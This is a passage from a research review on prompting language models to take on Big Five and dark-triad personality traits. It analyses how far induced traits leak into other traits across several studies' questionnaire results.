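These results look much more like the mixture described in the previous section than like full independence. Target traits moved by 3.9 points on average and off-target traits by 1.2, counting movement in either direction. Openness rose by 2.7 points when the prompt changed extraversion. Sixteen of the 20 off-target changes went in the direction that an evaluative factor predicts, as did 88 of the 100 across all five models. Fitz and colleagues give no measure of spread for these scores, so the smallest changes could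 be noise, but noise can't produce a count this lopsided.

Human correlations have the same signs, so the count doesn't distinguish an evaluative factor from a good imitation of people. The effect of conscientiousness on openness is more informative. In all five models, openness was 0.2 to 0.9 points lower under the high-conscientiousness prompt than under the low-conscientiousness one. Both traits are favourable, and they correlate at +0.20 in people, so either explanation predicts a rise. The wording of the prompts is a better explanation, since they describe a conscientious person as extremely orderly and practical, and an open one as extremely spontaneous.

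Changing the prompt from low to high extraversion raised narcissism in all five models, by 3.1 to 3.6 points. As noted earlier, an evaluative factor should make a more extraverted character less narcissistic, so this is strong evidence that evaluation is not the only source of leakage. The increase is also far larger than the human correlation of 0.49 would suggest, which again points to overlap in meaning. A character who is extremely bold and assertive already has some of the dominance that defines narcissism.

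When a neutral prompt described GPT-4.1 as neither high nor low on openness, and mentioned no other trait, all eight measured traits moved to about 3. Agreeableness fell from 4.13 to 3.03 and psychopathy rose from 1.33 to 3.00. The middle option on the answer scale is "neither accurate nor inaccurate", so the model probably carried the description's wording into its answers. This is a form of item echo in which the prompt repeats the answer scale instead of the item, and it can create leakage into every trait. It doesn't affect the matrix above, which leaves out the neutral prompts, but it is a reason to be cautious about the middle level in any similar design.

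Subtracting low-setting scores from high-setting scores also hides shifts common to both settings. GPT-4.1's agreeableness fell by 0.4 points under the high-extraversion prompt and by 0.7 under the low one, but the matrix shows only the difference, +0.3. Without a persona, the model describes itself as agreeable and conscientious, and any extreme persona may partly override those defaults.

### All five traits at once

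In the factorial experiment, every prompt set each of the five traits to either extremely low or extremely high. Pairing the 32 combinations with 50 biographies gave 1,600 questionnaires per model. The swing for each trait is the difference between the median score on the 800 questionnaires where the prompt set it high and the median on the 800 where the prompt set it low.

The previous section's prediction of 0.8 points for a pure evaluative factor applies when a prompt naming one trait moves that trait by the full 4 points. In general, the prediction is a fifth of the single-trait swing, because each trait supplies a fifth of the evaluative content when the prompt sets all five. The last column of the table gives this prediction for each model.

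| Model | Average swing, one trait named | Average swing, all five set | Predicted by a pure evaluative factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 | 0.71 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 | 0.60 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 3.15 | 2.18 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 | 0.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 2.56 | 1.34 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
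| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 2.73 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 1.55 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

(For Mistral and Mixtral, the preprint's trait-by-trait figures in this experiment duplicate those of two Llama models and contradict the averages printed beneath them. The table uses the printed averages.)

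The top four models moved three to four times as far as a pure evaluative factor predicts. They could evidently give a character high conscientiousness and low agreeableness in the same description, at least on paper. The bottom three were much closer to the prediction, but they also responded weakly to prompts that named a single trait. A model that can't follow a long description would show the same small swings even without an evaluative factor.

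This argument has a gap because the published swings are differences between medians. Suppose a model becomes wholly good or wholly bad according to the majority of its instructions. Of the 16 profiles that set conscientiousness high, 11 have a favourable majority, so the model would score 5 on conscientiousness for those and 1 for the other five. The mean is 3.75, but the median is 5. For the profiles that set conscientiousness low, the mean is 2.25 and the median is 1. The means therefore differ by 1.5 points, the limit given in the previous section, while the medians differ by the full 4. The published medians count against an evaluative factor that averages the instructions, but they can't exclude one that switches sharply between a good character and a bad one.

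Other results do rule out a sharp switch. A prompt that names one trait is entirely favourable or entirely unfavourable, so a sharp switch would have sent Flan-PaLMChilla's openness to one extreme or the other instead of leaving it near 3.00. For newer models, Fitz and colleagues tested a profile with low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high extraversion. If the models followed the majority of the instructions, which were unfavourable, extraversion would fall to 1. If they averaged the instructions, all three traits would score about 2.3. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 on agreeableness, 1.2 on conscientiousness and 4.5 on extraversion. The other four models scored between 3.6 and 4.6 on extraversion and at most 2.5 on each of the other two traits.

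### Leakage or a diluted prompt

In every model, trait scores moved less when the prompt set all five traits than when it set only one. One possible reason is leakage. In the single-trait experiment, a prompt for high agreeableness is also favourable overall, which may raise the agreeableness score further. In the factorial experiment, the instructions for the other four traits may cancel most of that extra effect.

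The linear model shows how much leakage this explanation needs. It gives a target swing of 2α + 2β when the prompt names one trait and 2α + 2β/5 when it sets all five, where α is the effect of the instruction about the trait and β the effect of how favourable the description is. The difference is 8β/5. Off-target traits move by 2β in the single-trait experiment, which is 1.25 times that difference. For Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, the average swing fell from 3.15 to 2.18, so the off-target traits would have to move by about 1.2 points. Doing the calculation separately for each trait allows some traits to be more sensitive to evaluation than others:

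| Trait | Swing, one trait named | Swing, all five set | Off-target movement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.57 | 3.40 | 0.2 |
| Agreeableness | 3.38 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.13 | 1.77 | 1.7 |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 | 1.91 | 1.3 |
| Openness | 2.75 | 1.72 | 1.3 |

Leakage might explain the losses for conscientiousness and neuroticism, which did move when the prompt targeted other traits, but it can't explain the rest. To explain the loss for openness, leakage would have to move it by 1.3 points whenever the prompt targeted another trait, but its median stayed near 3.00. Agreeableness would have to move by 1.6 points, and Serapio-García and colleagues describe it as similarly stable.

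The length of the prompt is a more likely cause for this model. A factorial prompt contains 52 adjectives, each preceded by "extremely", while a single-trait prompt contains at most about a dozen. The researchers note that language models generally perform worse as prompts get longer, and that text near the beginning or end has the most influence. Any one trait then gets a smaller share of the model's attention, and α falls. The Flan-PaLM results fit this explanation well, since the 540B model kept 69% of its single-trait swing and the 8B model kept 31%. But in the Llama 2 family the 70B model kept 42% and the 7B model 45%, which doesn't fit. Size alone also doesn't explain why Llama 2-Chat 70B matched Flan-PaLMChilla when the prompt set one trait but fell far behind it when the prompt set all five.

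Extraversion lost the least under the longer prompt, falling only 0.17 points in Flan-PaLMChilla and 0.11 in Flan-PaLM 62B. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that this is because it is the most commonly understood of the five traits. Its position in the prompt could also matter. In the five-trait prompts that Fitz and colleagues print, the extraversion adjectives come last, immediately before the questionnaire item. If the original experiment used the same order, that position may have helped extraversion. Shuffling the traits would be an easy way to test this.

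Some factorial prompts also contradict themselves. Those that set both extraversion and neuroticism high describe a person who is extremely cheerful and extremely depressed, and those that set both low describe someone who is extremely happy and extremely gloomy. Half of the 32 combinations have one of these contradictions. They may have reduced neuroticism's swing, but extraversion's swing shrank so little that they are unlikely to be the main problem.

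Leakage is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o. Its average swing fell from 3.54 to 2.52, and for leakage alone to explain that drop, off-target movement would have to be about 1.3 points. The preprint gives no off-target figures for GPT-4o, but off-target movement in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, averaged 1.0, counting movement in the direction an evaluative factor predicts as positive and movement the other way as negative. Leakage of that size would account for roughly four fifths of GPT-4o's drop. This is weak evidence because the models are different and the prompts differ slightly, but it suggests that the reason for the drop may vary from model to model. More capable models might leak more because they infer a more complete personality from the same few adjectives.

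The existing data from the factorial experiment could settle the question if one compares conscientiousness scores between the prompts that set agreeableness high and those that set it low. The scores should differ by about 0.26 points if leakage explains GPT-4o's drop, and should not differ if dilution alone does. Each group has 800 questionnaires, which is probably enough to detect a difference of that size.

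### Evaluation in the adjective list

Many of the adjectives for the low end of a trait are insults. Those for low agreeableness include "immoral", "dishonest" and "selfish", and those for low conscientiousness include "lazy" and "irresponsible". Low openness ought to describe a conventional person with little interest in art or abstract ideas, but its adjectives also include "unintelligent" and "unsophisticated". The words for low extraversion are milder, such as "silent" and "introverted", although the full list also includes "unfriendly" and "gloomy".

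The prompts therefore change how good or bad the person sounds along with the trait being described. When a prompt for low agreeableness also makes GPT-4.1 less conscientious, the model may be associating a particular kind of selfishness with carelessness, or it may be associating eleven bad qualities with bad qualities in general. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Prompts this harsh should be especially likely to affect traits they don't target, so the stability of Flan-PaLMChilla's openness is more impressive, and the unintended changes in GPT-4.1 are probably larger than milder descriptions would cause.

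The list happens to include all four of the words about money used earlier to illustrate Peabody's method. "Generous" and "stingy" belong to agreeableness, while "thrifty" and "extravagant" belong to conscientiousness. A prompt that sets both traits high therefore describes someone as extremely generous and extremely thrifty. Both words are favorable, but they suggest opposite spending habits. They are a small part of a long prompt, so it is impossible to isolate their effect in the published scores.

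A fairer test would lower a trait with neutral or even complimentary words, such as "blunt" and "competitive" for low agreeableness or "reserved" for low extraversion. If agreeableness still fell by several points but conscientiousness didn't change, the insults probably caused the leakage. If conscientiousness fell too, the model must associate the traits for some other reason.

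## Other questionnaire experiments that induce one trait

A list of a dozen extreme adjectives is an unusually forceful way to induce a trait. Other researchers have used a single questionnaire answer, one adjective, a short character portrait or a number out of 100. Milder prompts like these could help show whether the leakage in GPT-4.1 came from the insults in its prompts, but most of the studies published only the target trait's score.

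### Early work with BERT and GPT-2

In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) tested BERT and GPT-2, which predate chatbots and can't follow instructions. They took statements such as "I am always the life of the party" from a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and put one in front of each question from the same questionnaire. The model then filled a blank in the question with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always". The expected and observed changes in trait scores correlated at 0.40 in BERT and 0.54 in GPT-2.

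This is the most direct form of item echo, because the prompt is itself one of the questions. Caron and Srivastava noticed that a model could do well by copying, so they reran the analysis using the model's unprompted answer to the repeated question. The correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40. After each statement, the models answered only the ten questions about the same trait, so this test produced no off-target scores.

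A second experiment offers weak evidence of leakage. Its prompts were 1,119 Reddit comments in which people describe their own personalities. The researchers scored all five traits and looked for the words that shifted each score most. "Lazy" was among the words that lowered agreeableness, although laziness belongs to conscientiousness, and "great" was among those that raised extraversion. An evaluative factor would explain both. But people who call themselves lazy may also say other unflattering things about themselves, and those could have lowered the agreeableness score.

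### One adjective or a whole portrait

In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) published a full response matrix, which most later studies lack. Their questionnaire, the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), turns standard Big Five statements into multiple-choice questions. They gave the 120-item version to an early GPT-3.5 model with several kinds of prompt. The simplest was one sentence, such as "You are an open person". Their method, Personality Prompting or P², replaces the adjective with keywords from psychological research, then has the model write a short portrait of someone with those qualities. The portrait goes before every question.

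| Prompt | Induced trait | Extra. | Agree. | Consc. | Neur. | Open. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.83 | 3.12 | 3.50 |
| One adjective | Extraversion | **4.58** | 4.75 | 4.79 | 1.42 | 3.67 |
| | Agreeableness | 3.58 | **4.45** | 4.92 | 1.62 | 3.67 |
| | Conscientiousness | 3.46 | 4.62 | **4.96** | 1.50 | 3.92 |
| | Neuroticism | 2.92 | 4.08 | 4.29 | **2.83** | 3.62 |
| | Openness | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.79 | 1.67 | **4.12** |
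| Portrait (P²) | Extraversion | **4.58** | 4.29 | 4.54 | 1.58 | 3.58 |
| | Agreeableness | 3.42 | **5.00** | 4.75 | 1.71 | 3.71 |
| | Conscientiousness | 3.08 | 4.29 | **4.92** | 1.75 | 3.33 |
| | Neuroticism | 2.86 | 3.92 | 3.88 | **3.75** | 3.54 |
| | Openness | 3.92 | 4.25 | 3.50 | 2.12 | **4.54** |

When the prompts used one adjective, the four favourable ones produced similar profiles, with very high agreeableness and conscientiousness and very low neuroticism. Of the four adjectives, "agreeable" produced the lowest agreeableness. Target traits rose by 0.58 points on average, while off-target traits moved by an average of 0.82 points, counting movement in either direction. Of all the questionnaire results so far, these are the closest to a pure evaluative factor, but extraversion and openness don't fit it. Extraversion rose only under its own adjective and fell under "agreeable" and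 "conscientious". Openness rose a little under every adjective, but most under its own.

The unprompted scores are a poor baseline, however. GPT-3.5's answers to the questions for a single trait had standard deviations between 1.22 and 1.76, compared with an average of about 1 for people and a maximum possible value of 2. A spread that large comes from agreeing with statements that contradict each other. Any description that makes the answers consistent will therefore change the scores, whatever trait it names. This probably explains why even the "neurotic" prompt raised agreeableness and conscientiousness by about half a point, and it may explain why that prompt lowered neuroticism from 3.12 to 2.83.

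Comparing the prompts with one another avoids the problem. For each trait, the table below compares the neuroticism prompt with the average of the favourable prompts that targeted neither neuroticism nor that trait.

| Measured trait | Difference with one adjective | Difference with a portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| Agreeableness | −0.57 | −0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.54 | −0.38 |
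| Openness | −0.13 | 0.00 |

None of the scores rose, as an evaluative factor predicts. The differences are smaller with portraits, perhaps because a portrait leaves less of the character open than one adjective does. Given only an adjective, the model may fill in the rest from whether the word is a compliment. Portraits also made the prompts more selective: each trait reached its highest score under its own portrait, and target traits rose by 0.95 points on average while off-target traits moved by 0.65.

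The wording had its largest effect on the conscientiousness score under the openness prompt, which was 4.79 with the adjective and 3.50 with the portrait, lower than the neurotic character's 3.88. Similarly, the conscientiousness portrait gave the lowest openness score in the table. Fitz and colleagues found the same opposition between these traits in five newer models, but their prompts for low levels of a trait were full of insults. Insults can't be the cause here, because Jiang and colleagues induced only high levels and both traits are favourable.

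Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, separated the traits poorly even with portraits. The agreeableness portrait raised its conscientiousness score to 4.50, but the score was only 3.96 under the conscientiousness portrait. Its extraversion score was higher under the neuroticism portrait than under the extraversion portrait. Jiang and colleagues conclude that smaller models can't separate the traits, which is consistent with the weak control Serapio-García and colleagues found in their smaller models.

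### Sixteen narrower traits

*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Big Five with the sixteen traits of Raymond Cattell's 16PF model, such as warmth, dutifulness and distrust. Its method, Specific Attribute Control, prompts a model to express one trait at an intensity from 1 to 5. The prompt defines the trait, lists adjectives for each level and names the level to adopt. For warmth, the adjectives run from "mildly warm" to "extremely warm".

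The researchers tested levels 1, 3 and 5 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured all sixteen traits each time, with 15 questions per trait about things like how often or how willingly the model would cheer people up. That makes 11,520 questions per model and a complete 16-by-16 response matrix at each level. Target traits fell below their baseline at level 1, stayed near it at level 3 and rose above it at level 5. For off-target traits, the paper reports only the ones that moved most:

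| Induced trait | Traits that moved most as it rose |
|---|---|
| Warmth | reserve and distrust fell |
| Friendliness | warmth and gregariousness rose, reserve fell |
| Gregariousness | introversion and reserve fell |
| Assertiveness | reserve fell |
| Introversion | reserve rose |
| Reserve | distrust rose, warmth fell |
| Distrust | anxiety and reserve rose |
| Anxiety | emotional stability fell |
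| Emotional stability | anxiety fell |
| Emotionality | anxiety and reserve moved, in mixed directions |
| Dutifulness | orderliness rose |
| Intellect | sensitivity and complexity rose |
| Complexity | intellect rose |

The traits in the right-hand column are mostly related in meaning to the target. For example, anxiety and emotional stability are opposites, and introversion and reserve are nearly synonyms. Some of these pairs wouldn't count as leakage in a Big Five study, because gregariousness, friendliness and introversion all belong to extraversion. An evaluative factor doesn't explain why dutifulness would affect orderliness more than it affects warmth. If some traits responded more strongly to evaluation, the same ones should lead the list for every target. Reserve comes closest, appearing for seven of the other twelve targets, but those are mostly social or emotional traits, and it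 doesn't appear for dutifulness, intellect or complexity.

The directions of the shifts are less informative, because every clear one is also consistent with a shift in favourability, provided that reserve and introversion count as unfavourable. A weak evaluative factor would move all sixteen traits slightly towards good or bad, and listing only the largest shifts would hide this.

The prompt also encourages leakage between traits, because it warns the model that the adjustment "may affect other traits differently, depending on their nature", and each question names both the induced trait and the measured one. The model is therefore answering something like "how anxious is a distrustful person?" This resembles the task of Peabody and Goldberg's judges, who rated the meanings of words and exaggerated the correlations found in ratings of real people. Knowing what the trait words mean would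 be enough to produce this result, which Chittem and colleagues interpret as evidence that the models have internalised a coherent personality structure.

Naming the trait may have distorted the baseline too. In an ordinary questionnaire without trait names, Claude scored 1.50 on distrust and 1.10 on emotionality. In the SAC baseline, which names each trait but induces none, it scored 3.80 and 3.20. The questions also differ, so the names may not account for the whole increase.

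Chittem and colleagues also tried P² portraits on the sixteen traits. Instead of rising, the target trait fell below its unprompted score for 11 of the 16 traits in Claude and 10 in Gemini, but only three in GPT-4o. They attribute this to the method's inability to handle so many narrow traits. Claude's scores suggest instead that it gave much the same answer to every question, which would produce scores close to the middle. Its warmth fell from 4.90 to 2.30 under a portrait of a warm person, and its induced scores on the first eight traits in the results all lie between 2.30 and 3.10.

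### Questions that don't move with the rest of the trait

Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, used minimal prompts such as "You have High Extraversion", with a high and a low version for each Big Five trait. The paper appeared in 2026, but all six of its models were old by then. Each model took a 50-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times under each of the ten prompts. The table gives the difference between the high and low scores on the target trait.

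| Model | Extra. | Agree. | Consc. | Neur. | Open. | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.78 | 3.79 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.76 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 3.83 | 2.86 | 3.59 | 3.90 | 3.21 | 3.48 |
| Gemma 2 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.12 | 3.98 | 2.48 | 3.38 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.99 | 2.73 | 3.07 | 2.82 | 1.83 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 2.38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.13 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.79 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

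The best models moved almost as far as GPT-4o did with Serapio-García and colleagues' long adjective lists, so harsh wording isn't necessary for a large change. Kao and Volkova scored only the ten questions about the target trait. Scoring the other 40 questions in each of their 6,000 runs could have provided a response matrix for all six models.

They did examine individual questions, and the answers to some didn't follow the prompt. Under low agreeableness, Gemma 2 averaged 1.33, close to the minimum, yet it never agreed that it insults people. Claude 3 Haiku didn't agree in 99 of 100 runs, and Gemini didn't in 95. Under low openness, the question each model most often answered contrary to the prompt was about mental ability, such as being "quick to understand things" or having "a rich vocabulary". This happened in at least 89 of 100 runs.

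When prompted for low openness, the models described someone conventional but still clever. A pure evaluative factor would make the character both more conventional and less clever, because low openness is unfavourable. The result may have little to do with how the models represent openness, because chatbots rate their own intellect highly by default. Chittem and colleagues' three models all scored above 4 on intellect without a persona. The short prompt may have left that default in place, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues' adjectives for low openness include "unintelligent".

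Kao and Volkova conclude that models drift towards socially desirable answers when a prompt asks for a low level of a trait. Neuroticism can test this explanation because its low end is the desirable one. Averaged over the six models, scores missed the end of the scale by 0.53 points with the low-neuroticism prompt and by 0.35 with the high one, although desirability alone should have made the low prompt easier to follow. Low levels therefore seem harder to induce for some other reason as well, perhaps a general tendency to agree with statements. But the gap between low and high was larger for the other four traits, especially openness, so desirability probably contributes too.

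### Numerical levels and mixed profiles

In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) used a prompt called Big5-Scaler, which describes each trait and gives it a value, such as 80 out of 100. In the first test, the prompt mentioned only the target trait and set it to the maximum. With the simplest version of the prompt, Alpaca 7B's scores rose by 0.29 to 0.58 points on four traits, but its neuroticism fell from 3.01 to 2.73. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing negative emotion. That explanation is weaker for Alpaca than for commercial chatbots, because its makers only fine-tuned it on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Jiang and colleagues had also raised Alpaca's neuroticism from 2.75 to 3.46 with a portrait. When Cho and Cheong repeated the portrait method on a longer questionnaire, neuroticism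 fell, so Alpaca's results may depend heavily on details of the test.

In the second test, Cho and Cheong raised the target trait's assigned value from 0 to 90 in steps of 10 and kept the other four at 50, using versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-4. The correlation between the assigned value and the resulting score was usually above 0.85, though correlation is a poor measure of how far the score moved. This design is unusually good for detecting leakage because the prompt specifies the other traits, so the model doesn't have to guess them. If they moved anyway, the target would be overriding an explicit instruction. However, Cho and Cheong recorded only the target's score, so their results don't show whether the other traits moved.

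They also gave all five traits random values at once, and separately copied the profiles of 17 graduate students. The models reproduced the students' scores with a typical error of about 1.8, barely better than the roughly 2.0 for randomly generated scores. We can't tell from this whether the traits affected one another or the models just responded weakly, since either would raise an error averaged over all five traits.

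*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set all five Big Five traits at once, using only high or low levels. It created ten personas for each of the 32 combinations and gave them the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). The instructions had large effects on all five traits in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because every trait is a target, leakage between traits has to show up as a weaker effect of each instruction.

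A pure evaluative factor can produce an effect that psychologists would call large. They often measure effect size by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation within the groups, and conventionally call a result of 0.8 or more large. In the linear model from earlier, a pure evaluative factor gives a difference of 0.8 points between personas with the trait set high and those with it set low, and the other four instructions create a standard deviation of 0.8 points within each group. The effect size is therefore exactly 1, so only effects well above 1 would be evidence against the factor.

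### Telling the sources of leakage apart

The table compares what the studies measured.

| Study | Models | Prompt | Questionnaire | Target change | Off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caron and Srivastava | BERT, GPT-2 | one questionnaire statement | 50 items | correlation with expected change 0.40 and 0.54 | not measured in the main test |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Alpaca 7B | adjectives or a portrait, high level only | MPI, 120 items | GPT-3.5: +0.58 with one adjective, +0.95 with a portrait | full matrix; GPT-3.5 averages 0.82 and 0.65 |
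| *PersonaLLM* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | all five traits high or low | BFI, 44 items | large effects | every trait is a target |
| Chittem and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | one of 16 traits at level 1, 3 or 5 | 15 questions per trait | rises with the level | largest movers only |
| Cho and Cheong | Alpaca 7B, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 | numerical trait values | MPI, BFI, IPIP-NEO-120 | correlation with assigned value mostly above 0.85 | target only |
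| Kao and Volkova | six smaller models | "You have High/Low" and a trait | 50 items | 1.5 to 3.6 points from low to high | target only |

All of these results are based on models' descriptions of themselves. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that when 11 models were given persona prompts, their BFI answers were about as internally consistent as people's, but their scores had a correlation of only about 0.06 with their behaviour.

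Leakage between traits in questionnaire answers could come from overlap in the meaning of trait words, imitation of how traits go together in people, or a general shift towards the favourable or unfavourable end of the traits. Many results fit all three explanations. For instance, a neurotic GPT-3.5 character is less extraverted, and neurotic people tend to be too. The two traits correlated at −0.44 among the 94 people in *ActTraitBench* (2026). *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moving one Big Five trait consistently shifted others, and compares this to the correlations between traits in people.

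The explanations predict different results for some pairs of traits in Jiang and colleagues' matrix, so the matrix can partly separate them. With the conscientiousness portrait, GPT-3.5 scored 3.08 on extraversion, almost as low as the neurotic character's 2.86. Conscientious people tend to be more extraverted, with a correlation of 0.39 in *ActTraitBench*, and both traits are favourable, so either of those explanations would predict a higher score. Only overlap in meaning predicts the low score, if words like "organized" and "thorough" suggest someone quiet.

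The results for openness give some support to the idea that the character's traits correlate as they do in people. Both the adjective and the portrait for openness made the character more extraverted than the prompts for agreeableness or conscientiousness did, and in people extraversion correlates more strongly with openness than with either of those traits. If the model were imitating people, the prompts for extraversion should also have made the character especially open, but they didn't.

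The best evidence for an evaluative shift is that single favourable adjectives produced similar characters, whichever trait they named. These characters were mainly alike in having high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, which also occur together in people, as a cluster called Stability. Imitation of people could explain that overlap, but it can't easily explain why "extraversive" raised agreeableness more than "agreeable" did.

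All of this comes from one obsolete model and from prompts for high levels only. Overlap in meaning is clearer in Chittem and colleagues' newer models, but a list of the largest changes can't be used to test for the other two sources. The unscored answers from Kao and Volkova's runs would be more useful, because they cover both ends of every trait and the prompts contain no descriptive adjectives beyond the trait's name. If prompting for low agreeableness still lowered conscientiousness in those runs, the insulting words in longer prompts couldn't be the only cause.

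## Prompting for one dark trait, and prompting for a good or bad impression

The direction of leakage among the Big Five doesn't show whether a model is making an evaluative shift or imitating people well. The dark triad allows a sharper test because its three traits are all undesirable, but they partly conflict with one another, and one is associated with several desirable traits.

### Where a "bad" factor and distinct traits disagree

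The dark traits overlap in meaning, which alone should cause some leakage. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) describes their common core as callous utility maximisation, which is close to the dark factor D. A prompt for any of the three traits implies a character willing to use other people.

The characters differ in how they go about it. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) contrasts the planning, reputation building and coalition building of Machiavellianism with the impulsivity of psychopathy, and treats a grandiose sense of self as unique to narcissism. Combining these definitions with the human correlations given at the start gives six places where the two hypotheses predict opposite signs:

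| Trait the prompt raises | Measured trait | Single "bad" factor | Distinct traits | Basis for the last prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Extraversion | falls | rises | correlation of 0.49 in people |
| Narcissism | Openness | falls | rises | correlation of 0.25 |
| Narcissism | Neuroticism | rises | falls | correlation of −0.20 |
| Narcissism | Conscientiousness | falls | rises slightly | correlation of 0.11 |
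| Psychopathy | Anxiety | rises | falls | low anxiety is a facet of psychopathy |
| Machiavellianism | Impulsiveness | rises | falls | Machiavellian people plan |

The last two rows need narrower scores than a Big Five questionnaire usually reports. Psychopathy barely correlates with overall neuroticism (0.08), probably because neuroticism includes impulsiveness and angry hostility as well as anxiety.

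The three dark traits all correlate positively in people, so both hypotheses predict that raising one will raise the other two. With a matrix limited to the dark triad, researchers can therefore separate the hypotheses only by the size of the leakage, unless they also look at individual questions. Two items in the Short Dark Triad (SD-3) are well suited to this. One, from the Machiavellianism scale, is about waiting for the right time to get back at people, and the other, from the psychopathy scale, is about payback needing to be quick and nasty. A model prompted to be psychopathic should agree more with both if it is simply being bad, but only with the second if it is being impulsive.

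### A full matrix for the dark triad

In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) induced each dark trait separately and published the scores on all three traits each time. This appears to be the only complete set of such scores for prompts. The test was a side check in a study of gender stereotypes, for which six models wrote 23,400 short texts as Indian workers with assigned personalities.

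Each prompt is one sentence describing a person. The high-Machiavellianism prompt describes someone who manages information, alliances and timing for personal advantage, and the low one describes someone open and straightforward. Kumar and colleagues gave the SD-3 to one model under each of the six prompts. They call the model GPT 5.2 in one place and GPT-5 nano in another. Each trait on the SD-3 has nine items, so its score can range from 9 to 45, with a midpoint of 27.

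| Prompted trait | Machiavellianism, high / low prompt | Narcissism, high / low prompt | Psychopathy, high / low prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | **44 / 12** | 27 / 25 | 27 / 18 |
| Narcissism | 25 / 16 | **44 / 10** | 19 / 13 |
| Psychopathy | 27 / 17 | 23 / 18 | **37 / 10** |

Target traits moved by 31 points on average and off-target traits by about 7, which is 3.4 and 0.8 points on the usual scale from 1 to 5. All six off-target changes were in the same direction as the target, as both hypotheses predict, but their sizes are hard to reconcile with a single factor. If one factor produced all the changes, some traits could respond more than others, but the ratio between any two traits' changes would be the same under every prompt. Machiavellianism moved 16 times as far as narcissism under the Machiavellianism prompts, but only about a quarter as far under the narcissism prompts.

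Across the six prompts, the correlation is 0.34 between Machiavellianism and narcissism (0.34 in humans), 0.60 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy (0.58 in humans), and 0.25 between narcissism and psychopathy (0.37 in humans). Six profiles are far too few to conclude much from this close match, and stronger or weaker prompts would change the correlations. But the three traits clearly weren't interchangeable in the model's answers.

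Item echo probably explains much of the change in the target traits' scores. The high-narcissism prompt describes someone who seeks out influential people and expects a central role, and the SD-3 has items about getting to know important people and being the centre of attention. The prompts for the other two traits follow their items about as closely. A prompt can also echo another trait's items. One Machiavellianism item is about getting important people on your side, so the narcissism prompt could have raised the score on that item too. That item can account for at most 4 of the 9 points by which Machiavellianism rose.

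No off-target score was above the midpoint, even when the prompt described a thoroughly unpleasant person. But Kumar and colleagues give no scores for the model without a persona, so it is unclear how well the prompts separated the traits. Chatbots usually start low on these traits (GPT-4.1 scored 1.33 out of 5 on psychopathy without a prompt), so a score at the midpoint could be a large rise. They also give no measure of spread, and the whole-number totals suggest a single run per prompt.

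The stories contain a hint of leakage outside the questionnaire. In one pair, the model wrote as a female and a male domestic worker, both with the high-psychopathy prompt. The man is openly defiant and orders food at his employer's expense, which fits the impulsive rule-breaker the prompt describes. The woman secretly sells cooking oil and lies about it, which looks more like Machiavellianism. Two stories prove little, but here the traits that the prompt didn't specify seem to have depended on the character's gender.

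Kumar and colleagues didn't give the model a Big Five questionnaire, so their results don't test any of the four narcissism predictions in the table. The closest evidence is the reverse experiment described earlier, in which Fitz and colleagues raised narcissism in five models by prompting for extraversion, a result that favours distinct traits.

### Whether models resist psychopathy

Lee and colleagues prompted four models for high and low levels of all eight traits and measured the results with TRAIT, their scenario test. TRAIT has about 1,000 questions per trait, and the score is the percentage on which the model prefers an option typical of someone high in that trait. They used three prompt templates from earlier studies and added an explanation of the trait to each. They concluded that prompting could not elicit certain traits, with high psychopathy as their main example.

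The detailed scores support a weaker claim. The table shows psychopathy scores under each template and each dark trait's average rise from its unprompted score.

| Model | Psychopathy, no persona | Psychopathy, high prompt (three templates) | Rise in psychopathy | Rise in Machiavellianism | Rise in narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 37.3, 80.0, 99.7 | 72.0 | 87.8 | 91.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.7 | 97.4, 99.5, 99.9 | 89.2 | 75.4 | 80.1 |
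| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.9 | 56.7, 90.8, 81.0 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 59.7 |
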